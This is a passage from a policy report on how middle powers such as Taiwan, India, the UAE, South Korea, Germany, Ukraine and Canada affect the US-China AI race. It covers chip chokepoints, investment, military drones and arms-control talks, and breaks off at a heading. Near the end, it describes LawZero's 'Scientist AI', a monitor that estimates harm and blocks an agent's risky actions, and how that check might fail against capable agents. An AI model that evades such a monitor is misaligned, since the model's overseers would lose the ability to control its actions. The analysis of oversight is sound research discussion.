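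Industrial AI would probably have little direct effect on the AI arms race, apart from changing American developers' revenue. A country that used industrial AI as leverage would be bargaining over its own independence.

### Retaliation, substitution and dependence

Taiwan shows why the threat to sell to China is hard to believe. China claims the island as its own territory, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter an invasion. Many Taiwanese also see TSMC as a "silicon shield", believing that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs the chips. If Taiwan diverted those chips to China, it would be arming its main enemy and giving the United States less reason to help. South Korea has a similar problem because it relies on about 28,500 American troops to deter North Korea. The Dutch are less exposed but rely on NATO.

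The suppliers also need American parts and permission. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix use American machines and design software. The two Korean companies also run large memory factories in China that need American approval for new equipment. In 2025 the US government replaced their open-ended permission with annual approvals, so it can renegotiate every year.

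Brookings lists several ways the United States might punish even a cautious coalition of middle powers. It could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, restrict cloud services, put tariffs on semiconductors or use its military alliances to apply pressure. A draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August suggests Washington may tolerate little independence. In the draft, the department told countries that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives". The immediate target seems to have been a new Chinese AI organisation, but the draft did not name China, so the wording could also cover a coalition of allies.

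China can retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of cheap, simple chips in the Netherlands. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers began to run short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The episode suggests that a country can control the world's most advanced chipmaking machines and still be vulnerable further down the supply chain.

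Replacing a supplier takes longer. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, where the American government could more easily keep production going. Intel wants to make chips for other companies, and Micron could expand its output of HBM. No company outside China is close to replacing ASML's EUV machines, and even the Chinese prototype took years and a great deal of state support. But threatening to withhold a product encourages buyers to find or build another source, even if the supplier never carries out the threat. Repeated use therefore weakens a chokepoint, so it is most useful for one important demand.

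These objections are strongest against a supplier that tries to force only the United States to slow down. They would matter much less if the United States and China had already agreed to limit their compute. TSMC and the HBM makers could then help both governments verify the limits, because their sales records would show roughly how many advanced AI chips existed, apart from those made in China. Inspectors would still have to count the chips that SMIC makes, which are the ones Washington would worry about most.

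## India and the United Arab Emirates: adopting and hosting AI

Writers who advise middle powers against building frontier models usually tell them to use AI well instead. India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country. The United Arab Emirates is building one of the largest AI data-centre projects outside the United States with American companies. Neither country has a frontier developer, but both help fund the companies that are racing. The Emirates probably contribute much more, because they supply capital and data centres while most Indian users pay nothing.

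### India's programme has spent little so far

In 2024 the Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth about ₹103 billion (a little over $1 billion). According to the government's Press Information Bureau, it offers researchers and companies more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, for ₹65 (about 70 cents) an hour. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government pays the whole compute bill for start-ups building large general-purpose models and 40% of the bill for other work.

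By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian models and approved subsidised compute for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The programme had produced 62 prototypes and 20 working applications. The approved compute came to 9.3 million GPU-hours, enough to run the 38,000 chips for only about ten days, although that total may not include compute for the start-ups training the largest models.

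Spending has also fallen far short of the plan. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government spent ₹19 crore in the first year, cut the second year's budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for the third. Together that is less than a fifth of the five-year sum. More than 85% of the compute subsidy went to Indian generative models, so India has not really followed the advice to leave model-building to others. Its models have a narrower purpose than frontier models, though. The government-backed BharatGen Param2, for example, covers 22 Indian languages.

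In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. By The Tribune's final count, 92 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States and China. The declaration is not binding, and Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, notes that it avoided the issue of frontier AI being concentrated in a few countries and companies. Thirteen developers also promised to publish anonymous data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that delegates had discussed loss of control urgently in the corridors but left it out of the official outcome.

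The summit did better at raising money. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. But the two largest pledges, $110 billion from Reliance Industries over seven years and $100 billion from Adani Group by 2035, would provide only a little over $50 billion in the first two years if the companies spend evenly.

India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, at the summit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, urged the countries present to build their own AI on American technology. "Real AI sovereignty means owning and using best-in-class technology," he said. Sovereign AI usually means models, data centres or services that a state can run without another state's permission, and Kratsios was not offering that degree of independence.

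### The Emirates host data centres and invest in developers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The Emirates got access to Nvidia chips and other advanced American technology. In return, they agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

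The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, pays for it, while OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund expected the first 200 megawatts to be complete in the third quarter of 2026. G42 announced the completion of the two buildings only in December 2026, when the site was beginning the tests that come before normal operation (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). The delay from the third-quarter forecast was short, and the original target had been the end of 2026.

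War has been a bigger problem. In March 2026 Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reported that Emirati officials were planning to spread the rest of the campus across the country, put some of it underground and protect it with missile interceptors. G42 said work was progressing as planned. A country that hosts another state's AI can become a military target even if it builds no frontier models or weapons.

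Emirati funds also own shares in competing AI companies. MGX, the state-owned investor in Stargate, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi in the autumn of 2026, and that funds in the region were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

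The Emirates also have their own open-weight models. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi has published the Falcon series since 2023. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a small model for mathematical and scientific reasoning. They built it on Alibaba's Qwen model and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. Four months earlier, the Emirates had promised to cut AI ties with China, but using a Chinese open-weight model does not require dealing with its developer.

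India and the Emirates now also work together. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a deal in which G42 will install an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India, capable of eight billion billion calculations a second. The Emirates provide the money, Cerebras supplies the chips, and Indian law governs the data. Joshi considers full independence unrealistic for most countries and prefers a managed dependence on several partners. Relying on several partners spreads the risk, but an American export ban on the chips would still affect both countries.

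### Why using AI may pay better than building it

Leicht makes the economic case in an essay on strategy for middle powers. These countries are unlikely to catch up at the frontier, but they can buy AI at market prices. As AI gets cheaper, whatever is still scarce becomes more valuable, which might include robots, factories, industrial data or the capacity to make a drug that an AI has designed. A country that is strong in one of these areas benefits whenever AI improves, no matter who improves it.

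India's economy produces about $4 trillion a year, so if AI raised output by 1%, India would gain about $40 billion a year. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at $50 billion a year, before the company pays for chips, staff and electricity. India could gain almost as much from a modest improvement across its economy as from owning a company with OpenAI's sales, and at far less risk. India has shown no sign yet of a 1% gain, and 20 working applications will not produce one.

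Leicht and Ball, who also favour adoption, leave two difficult questions open. The first is how a country can guarantee its access to foreign models, which the withdrawal of Fable 5 made urgent. The second is how it can support its citizens if income moves from workers to owners of capital, and from its own economy to the countries that build AI. Caudron's case for Europe also leaves the second question open, since a country can use AI well and still send much of the profit abroad.

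Adoption can affect the race apart from the revenue it brings. Leicht compares advanced AI to a multiplier on a country's existing industry and armed forces. Suppose a new model raises industrial output by 20%. If American industry produces 100 units, it gains 20. If allies that produce another 50 units also use the model, the combined gain is 30. The larger gain gives Washington a stronger reason to want the model first. But with its allies' industry added to its own, the United States can also match China's industry with a smaller lead in AI. Leicht stresses this second effect because it gives the allies something to bargain with. A government that mainly fears China's industrial strength might feel less pressure to race as a result, but one that wants the largest possible lead would not.

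### How much money reaches frontier developers

OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly users in India in February 2026, which makes the country look like a major source of funds. The head of OpenAI's Indian business said that the number had doubled since January, but did not say how many of those users paid (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026).

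App-store data suggest that few Indians pay for AI apps. The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads* reports an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that India accounts for about 20% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps and 1% of the money people spend in them. Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026) puts those shares at 16% and under 1%. AI apps earned a little over $5 billion worldwide in 2025, so India's share was about $50 million. Spending has probably grown since, but Indians spent only $345 million on purchases in all apps, including games, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI, entertainment push app revenue to record $345 mn in Q2* (2026).

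These figures leave out subscriptions bought on websites and contracts with companies, which could be much larger. One way to include them is to assume that India provides 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. *Anthropic Revenue Reportedly Surges Past $11.5 Billion* (Jha, 2026) reports second-quarter sales equal to about $46 billion a year. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $96 billion, 1% of which is $960 million. India's share could be higher, since Anthropic calls India its second-largest market and Indian software firms are heavy users. At 3%, it would be $2.9 billion.

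For scale, the table compares these sums with the $1.25 billion a month Anthropic agreed to pay xAI for compute. The fourth row assumes that Emirati funds supply a third of the OpenAI financing round, which is a guess.

| Source of money | Approximate size | How long it would cover Anthropic's payments to xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Indian spending in AI apps, 2025 | $50 million | 1 day |
| Indian revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at 1% of their total | $960 million a year | 3 weeks |
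| The same, at 3% | $2.9 billion a year | 10 weeks |
| A third of OpenAI's proposed financing round | $7–10 billion | 5–8 months |
| First gigawatt of Stargate UAE | $30 billion | 2 years |

India therefore probably accounts for between a negligible share and a few per cent of what the two companies earn. Published figures do not allow a more precise estimate, and even the totals are uncertain, as investors had recently overestimated OpenAI's annual revenue by $20 billion.

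Developers also can't spend all of this revenue on the next model, because they have to run the current one for their users. If all $50 million of app spending had gone to OpenAI, it would have come to about four cents a month for each of its 100 million Indian users. The compute needed to serve an active user could easily cost more than that, in which case OpenAI is currently losing money on most of them. To change this, the company plans to show advertisements to people on its free and cheapest plans, as Gupta (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. It has also supplied more than 100,000 licences to Indian universities, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally*. Students who get used to ChatGPT may pay for it later, and that prospect may attract investment now.

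The Emirati sums are larger, but not all of the money speeds up the race. If Emirati funds did not invest, other investors would buy some of the shares, perhaps at a lower price. As in Europe, many of the chips would otherwise have gone to another data centre. Even the full 5 gigawatts would be less than 2% of the 300 gigawatts forecast for the world in 2030. The Emirates do add electricity, land and a partner willing to pay $30 billion before there are any customers.

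Developers regard Gulf money as hard to replace. In a leaked July 2025 memo to staff, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without capital from the Middle East. He disliked enriching authoritarian governments, but his competitors were already taking their money. An investor could in principle use this dependence to slow developers down, for instance by funding only those that accept outside testing. The published terms of the Emirati deals contain no such condition.

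India is also becoming a host. OpenAI will be the first customer of Tata's new data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity and possibly growing to 1 gigawatt. That would make India's role more like the Emirates', and India's electricity may eventually matter more to OpenAI than its Indian subscribers do.

### Whether open-weight models keep money from the leaders

A country can use AI without paying a frontier developer if its hospitals and ministries run open-weight models on their own machines. This reduces developers' revenue most where customers would otherwise have paid. If half of the $960 million moved to open models, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose $480 million, about what Anthropic pays xAI in twelve days. Moving an Indian student from free ChatGPT to free DeepSeek would take almost no revenue from OpenAI and might save it money.

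The same decision can help the followers, most of them Chinese, by giving them more users and more programmers who build on their work. But a hospital that downloads a model and runs it itself pays for electricity and chips, usually Nvidia's, and pays the developer nothing. Followers earn more when they run the models for customers, but a government worried about Chinese access to its data would avoid that arrangement.

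For a country that pays as little as India, both effects are probably small. In a rich country with many subscribers, American developers would lose more, and Washington would be more alarmed if the replacement were Chinese. An Indian or Emirati model would cause less alarm, but national models may themselves contain Chinese parts, as K2 Think does. Leicht also warns against relying on open models. He expects followers to find copying harder as a technology matures, governments to keep the most dangerous models closed, and the newest methods to need a lot of compute for each use. If he is right, customers who need the best performance will return to the leaders.

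### South Korea and national models that trail the frontier

South Korea is more ambitious than India or the Emirates. President Lee Jae-myung wants it to become one of the world's top three AI powers. His government planned to spend 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) on AI in 2026, some sixty times what India budgeted for its mission that year, although the Korean figure covers a wider range of programmes. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build national models that perform at least 95% as well as the leading foreign ones, with regular reviews to remove the weakest teams. The internet company Naver was among the first teams removed, in January 2026, because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen and the reviewers wanted original work.

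South Korea has built national models without buying less from the leaders. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had more paying subscribers there than in any other country except the United States. That October, Nvidia agreed to supply the Korean government and Korean companies with more than 260,000 chips. The purchase strengthens the American chip industry, but American developers cannot use those chips. While chips are scarce, a national model programme can therefore slow the leaders very slightly, even if its models never compete with theirs. If each of the Korean chips equals three H100s, the whole order, delivered over several years, provides less than half the computing power that Broadcom shipped for Google in one quarter of 2026.

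There is little evidence that the Korean, Indian and Emirati models themselves change how fast the leading developers work. Altman said he would bring releases forward after DeepSeek's R1, but no leading developer is known to have done so because of a model from these three countries. Formal models of AI races also predict that teams that cannot win will have little effect on the leaders' pace. Washington seems to regard these projects as customers rather than threats. Kratsios encouraged governments to develop their own AI as long as they built it on American technology.

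National models may have more influence on what the frontier companies sell. In Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026), OpenAI describes building Hindi voices and courting Indian developers and businesses, the customers that Indian models are meant to serve. Competition from Indian companies may have encouraged this, but India has so many users that OpenAI would have good reason to do it anyway. OpenAI can improve its Hindi without speeding up the race to superintelligence, but the improvement makes it harder for Indian model companies to find customers, and any that fail will leave their users with the frontier companies.

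A country that trails the leaders and releases open weights could affect the race more if its models matched the best Chinese ones, because its customers would come from every country. South Korea has the engineers, the money and the memory chips to try. If the United States and China agreed to pause, both would also want South Korea to stop so that it could not catch up.

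## Military AI in countries outside the frontier race

A country that doesn't develop frontier models can still take part in an ordinary arms race. Neither Germany nor Ukraine has a frontier developer, but both put AI into weapons, and Russia has answered Ukraine's drones with its own. Most of these weapons run on small models and cheap chips, so the programmes have little direct effect on American and Chinese developers. They can still contribute to an arms race between neighbours. Middle powers have proposed limits on military AI, but those limits have lost American support since 2024.

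*How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, Chatham House, 2026) describes three simultaneous AI races: to build the most capable models, to spread AI through the economy, and to find new uses for it. Smaller countries have a better chance in the last two, and rising defence budgets create demand for their technology. Venture capitalists put $7.7 billion into American and European defence start-ups in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Bego thinks military orders could help other countries build technology industries, as they once helped Silicon Valley.

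If investors come to doubt that frontier models will earn back their cost, they may move their money to cheaper models, which more countries can build. But governments that regard AI as a matter of national security may step in to keep frontier spending going. Only a very rich government could do that, and German or Ukrainian orders are far too small to support a frontier developer.

### Why a drone needs so little compute

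A strike drone mainly has to recognise a vehicle in a video image and steer towards it. A small image-recognition model can examine one image with about 10 billion calculations. Training takes about three times as many per image, so training the model on 100,000 images, each shown 300 times, takes roughly 10¹⁸ calculations. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶, a hundred million times as many. A single H100 chip running at a tenth of its top speed would train the drone's model in under three hours. In flight, a computer smaller than a credit card can run the model 30 times a second.

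Targeting software needs a more capable model than drones do, because it has to turn satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages into a list of possible targets. Bego notes that armed forces increasingly adapt commercial language models for this. Hacking also requires a very capable model, but a government can rent or download one instead of training it. Armies therefore rely on frontier developers or their followers for the best hacking tools, but hardly need either for drones.

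A treaty limiting large training runs would not affect most drones. Chip export controls are only slightly more effective. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a small Nvidia computer in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that could search for targets by itself.

### Ukraine and Russia copy each other

Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. For 2025 it planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones that pilots steer using video from an on-board camera, for roughly $2.6 billion, or less than $600 each. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had also received more than 1.5 million drones the year before, and that this was not enough.

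Most of these drones have little or no AI. Bego warns against overstating their autonomy, since the software mainly helps pilots lock on to a target and get past Russian jamming of the radio link. Even so, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that automatic guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At a 15% hit rate, an army uses almost seven $600 drones for each hit, which costs about $4,000. At 75%, it uses one or two, and a hit would cost about $1,100 even if the guidance added $200 to each drone.

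Russian forces found another way around jamming. In 2024 they began using large numbers of drones that unwind a thin optical cable behind them and so need no radio link, and Ukraine copied the idea. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military that year, and Russia did the same in 2025. This is an arms race in which each side's improvements prompt the other to improve. But Ukraine entered this race in response to an invasion, so the case is weak evidence of how Russia would react to a neighbour that armed itself in peacetime.

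Ukraine still depends on both countries in the frontier race. Its drone makers buy many of their motors, batteries and cameras from China, and its forces rely on the American satellite network Starlink. Bego reports that Ukraine's systems routinely outperform those of Western companies, and that its specialists have in turn helped Gulf states and the American military defend themselves against Iranian drones. The Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models in some of its experimental work on autonomous aircraft. The war in Ukraine has persuaded many military planners that they need commercial technology, which probably increases demand for military AI in both Washington and Beijing.

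### Germany's drone companies

The best-known German military AI company is Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021. It raised €600 million in 2025, at a valuation of about €12 billion. It has announced orders for 10,000 strike drones for Ukraine: 4,000 of an earlier model and 6,000 of the HX-2, which has a range of about 100 km. Together, these orders equal about 0.2% of the 4.5 million drones Ukraine planned to buy in a single year.

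Germany has also begun buying these drones. In February 2026 parliament's budget committee approved the first orders, worth about €540 million in total, from Helsing and a competitor, Stark. The drones are intended first for the German brigade in Lithuania. Torsten Reil, one of Helsing's founders, argues that Europe should develop systems it controls so that Europeans can decide how much autonomy to accept in them.

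This money buys airframes, explosives and software, and very little of it reaches a frontier developer. Helsing has an agreement with Mistral to develop AI models for defence, which may help Mistral but does not make it a rival to OpenAI. It is also hard to identify a Russian response to the German orders in particular, because Russia was already building drones by the million.

### Whether a neighbour can tell defence from attack

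The case for arming with drones is that they let a weaker country deter an invasion by threatening heavy losses. In CSIS's essay on restraint, Lonergan and Jensen suggest that machines could replace some American soldiers and so reduce the defence budget. The case for replacing soldiers is stronger in Ukraine, which has far fewer people than Russia, and in Germany, which struggles to recruit soldiers. A country that can defend itself may also depend less on American protection.

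The war supports part of this argument. Drones have made it extremely dangerous for either side to move tanks or troops near the front. But Russia continued to attack, so the war shows that drones can slow an invasion, not that they can deter one.

Weapons that a state acquires for defence can lead a neighbour to prepare for an attack. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that the severity of this security dilemma depends on whether defending is easier than attacking and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone if both are true, but if attacking is easier and the weapons look the same, even peaceful states have reason to arm quickly and perhaps to strike first.

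Small drones do fairly well on the first test and badly on the second. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones, smuggled into Russia in trucks, to attack strategic bombers at several air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. The drones were similar to the ones Ukrainian soldiers use to stop tanks. The bombers had been launching missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine could reasonably call the raid self-defence. But the bombers are also part of Russia's nuclear forces, and any nuclear power could conclude that a neighbour's cheap drones threaten its own bombers.

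The German drones in Lithuania raise the same difficulty. They could destroy tanks crossing the border, but they could also hit air defences and command posts on the other side before a NATO attack. Even though Germany has no plausible plan for such an attack, Russian officers have to consider what the weapons could do.

AI makes the second test harder to pass because much of a weapon's ability depends on its software. An overnight update can let a drone that needed a pilot find its own targets, with no visible change to the drone. Neighbours can interpret some choices more easily. Interceptor drones, which ram other drones in the air, are of little use for seizing territory, so a country that wanted to reassure its neighbours could spend more on those and less on long-range strike drones.

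In most of these cases the alarmed neighbour is not the United States or China, so the effect on the frontier race is limited. Taiwan is the main exception. In 2025 it announced plans to buy nearly 50,000 drones over two years to help repel a Chinese invasion. If the drones worked, Chinese leaders would have another reason to want better military AI, and the American government would probably want to stay ahead.

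### Fewer countries sign the REAIM documents

The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, in 2023. The resulting documents are voluntary. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) describes the loss of both great powers' support:

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
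| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending the last summit, in Spain, signed its declaration at first. The latest list, in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 signatories, including Germany, Ukraine, France, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and Pakistan. Besides the United States and China, the countries missing from the list include Russia, Israel, India, the United Arab Emirates, Poland and the three Baltic states.

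Several signatories have a hostile neighbour that did not sign. Ukraine signed without Russia, Pakistan without India, Armenia without Azerbaijan and South Korea without North Korea. A promise of restraint does little to calm a rivalry if only one side makes it. Greece and Türkiye, which have often come close to conflict, both signed.

*Pathways to Action*, the text that REAIM (2026) adopted, commits countries to little. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but they don't limit how many such weapons a country may build. The text begins with the benefits of military AI, such as keeping soldiers out of danger. It also leaves out three proposals from REAIM's expert commission: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks and a network of experts.

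Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible rules but fear binding themselves while their adversaries stay free. In his view, Russia and China are moving so fast that it is urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use. A government could sincerely follow that advice without limiting how many drones it buys.

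### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Many middle powers want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Resolutions they support pass easily in the UN General Assembly but are not legally binding. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), a resolution warning of "an emerging arms race" passed in committee in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. In *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the campaign reported that 163 states supported a resolution the following year.

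Countries that expect to need such weapons have been less supportive. In 2023, India voted against the first of these resolutions, and China, Israel, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained, Computer Weekly reported. Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states abstained on the next one, in December 2024.

Countries negotiate on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Supporters hoped the convention's review conference in November would open formal treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement.

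The UN arms conference ended on November 21 without a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the American government preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. An expert group will draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and only then will members decide whether it should be binding.

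The supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Russia, China and the United States never joined that ban, but it still led many countries to destroy their stocks. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. An autonomous weapons treaty that Russia did not join would probably come under the same pressure.

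### Whether smaller states' restraint reaches the Pentagon

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). He assumes that an "AI arms race" is under way and writes that "speed wins". He tells the department to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. In a speech that month, reported by Lokmat Times, he accused America's adversaries of "running a wartime arms race".

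Hegseth wants suppliers to be able to put their newest models into military use within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a main criterion for future purchases. A new board can waive any requirement not set by law, and he lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. New contracts must also allow "any lawful use" of a model. These rules reward developers for having the newest model and attaching few conditions to it.

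The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with leading AI companies were modest by the standards of frontier developers. Each was worth up to $200 million, enough to cover about five days of Anthropic's payments to xAI. The Pentagon probably influences the frontier race less through its spending than through its power to favour some companies and punish others, as it did when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

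Allies appear in the strategy only as a source of access, investment and ideas for American goals. Hegseth measures the United States against its adversaries, so he would have no reason, by his own argument, to slow down if Germany cancelled its drone orders. Smaller states might find it easier to speed the Pentagon up than to slow it down. One of his first projects, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI, much as Ukraine has done out of necessity. However, Hegseth does not mention Ukraine, and American officers had already been working on drone swarms for years.

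American votes at the UN also suggest that smaller states have little influence. In 2024 the United States supported a resolution on the risks of military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that a year later the United States was one of five countries to oppose a similar resolution, which passed in committee with 166 votes. The American delegation said the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had a new president by the second vote, while the other countries' position had hardly changed.

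Allied governments may have more influence as customers. American AI companies also want contracts with allied defence ministries, which could insist on testing and on a human decision before each attack. If a company built its main product to meet those requirements, American forces would get the same safeguards. But Hegseth wants models without such limits, and a company could easily sell a different version to each customer.

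In November, Trump and Xi agreed in bilateral talks to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Nine months earlier, both governments had declined to sign a similar principle in A Coruña. The REAIM countries may have made the idea familiar, since the United States and China had both endorsed their first document in 2023. But neither government is known to have credited the smaller states.

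## Canada and proposals for a coalition of middle powers

Canada is trying to depend less on American AI by working with other middle powers, mainly Germany. Their joint projects are small, and none requires the United States or China to slow down. Some AI safety researchers want middle powers to form a bloc that would force both countries to stop working towards superintelligence. In theory, the EU and India could start such a bloc by themselves. But the bloc would have trouble surviving American pressure, and its threats might speed up the race before they slowed it.

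### Canada invests in a model company

Prime Minister Mark Carney presented a national AI strategy, AI for All, on June 4, 2026. CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026) puts the new spending at over C$2.3 billion (about US$1.7 billion). Most of the plan concerns adoption. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 12% of Canadian businesses use AI, and the government wants 60% to do so by 2034.

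Canadians are wary of AI. In surveys that the strategy cites, 34% thought AI was good for society, 36% thought it was harmful, and half regarded it as a threat to humanity. The government wants people to trust AI so that they will use it more. It hopes to win them over with free training, a certificate for trustworthy AI products and C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models.

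Carney also wants Canada to be technologically independent. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* quotes his warning that AI "could be weaponised against us" if Canada kept depending on technology it did not own. Eight days after he presented the strategy, the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5.

The strategy would reduce this dependence only slightly. The government estimates that Canadian companies will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, and it expects large cloud companies to supply much of it. It is also negotiating with partners who have proposed 850 megawatts under Canadian control by then. That would be about 0.3% of the 300 gigawatts forecast worldwide.

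On October 29 Carney announced that Canada would buy a stake of up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.15 billion) in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. Nvidia, the telecoms company Bell and the German retail group Schwarz are also investing. According to the Canadian prime minister's office (2026), in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, the company will in return keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and put at least C$1.7 billion into Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030.

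The strategy describes Cohere as one of a handful of frontier model companies, but the models with the highest test scores come from American and Chinese developers. The government's whole stake would cover less than a month of Anthropic's payments to xAI for compute, so it is unlikely to make any American developer move faster.

Canada has probably influenced the race more through its researchers and engineers. Forster (2026) points out in *Canada's place at the AI frontier* that Canadian research shaped the industry, but the biggest AI companies grew abroad. Cohere draws a little talent away from the frontier if it keeps engineers in Toronto who would otherwise have joined OpenAI, but adds to it if it trains engineers who later move to California.

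### LawZero and the alliance with Germany

Canada's most distinctive contribution to AI safety is LawZero, a non-profit that Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. It is developing what it calls Scientist AI, which The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* describes as a system without memory or goals that is meant to act as a check on other models.

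Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers proposes to delete a set of files. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would cause harm, and ordinary software would block the deletion if the estimate was above a set limit. If Scientist AI has no goals of its own, it should have no reason to lie about the risk. But nobody has shown that this works for the most capable agents. Scientist AI might need to understand nearly as much as they do to judge their plans, and someone could then turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that acts on its answers.

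In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (about US$215 million) for this work (LawZero, 2026). The money will also pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership to obtain compute in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). The full amount equals more than two years of the British AI Security Institute's budget. If LawZero succeeds, every developer could get a cheaper way to control its agents. Some might then release more dangerous agents sooner, as with better filters.

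Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February. They want its members to use common AI models, share computing infrastructure and agree on how to evaluate safety. Cohere has since merged with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and both governments have announced support for the merged company's growth. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also met French, Dutch and Swiss officials in Berlin in November. Canada's strategy is less specific about the EU as a whole, promising to include AI in their partnership alongside critical minerals, clean energy and defence.

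### The Paris Call

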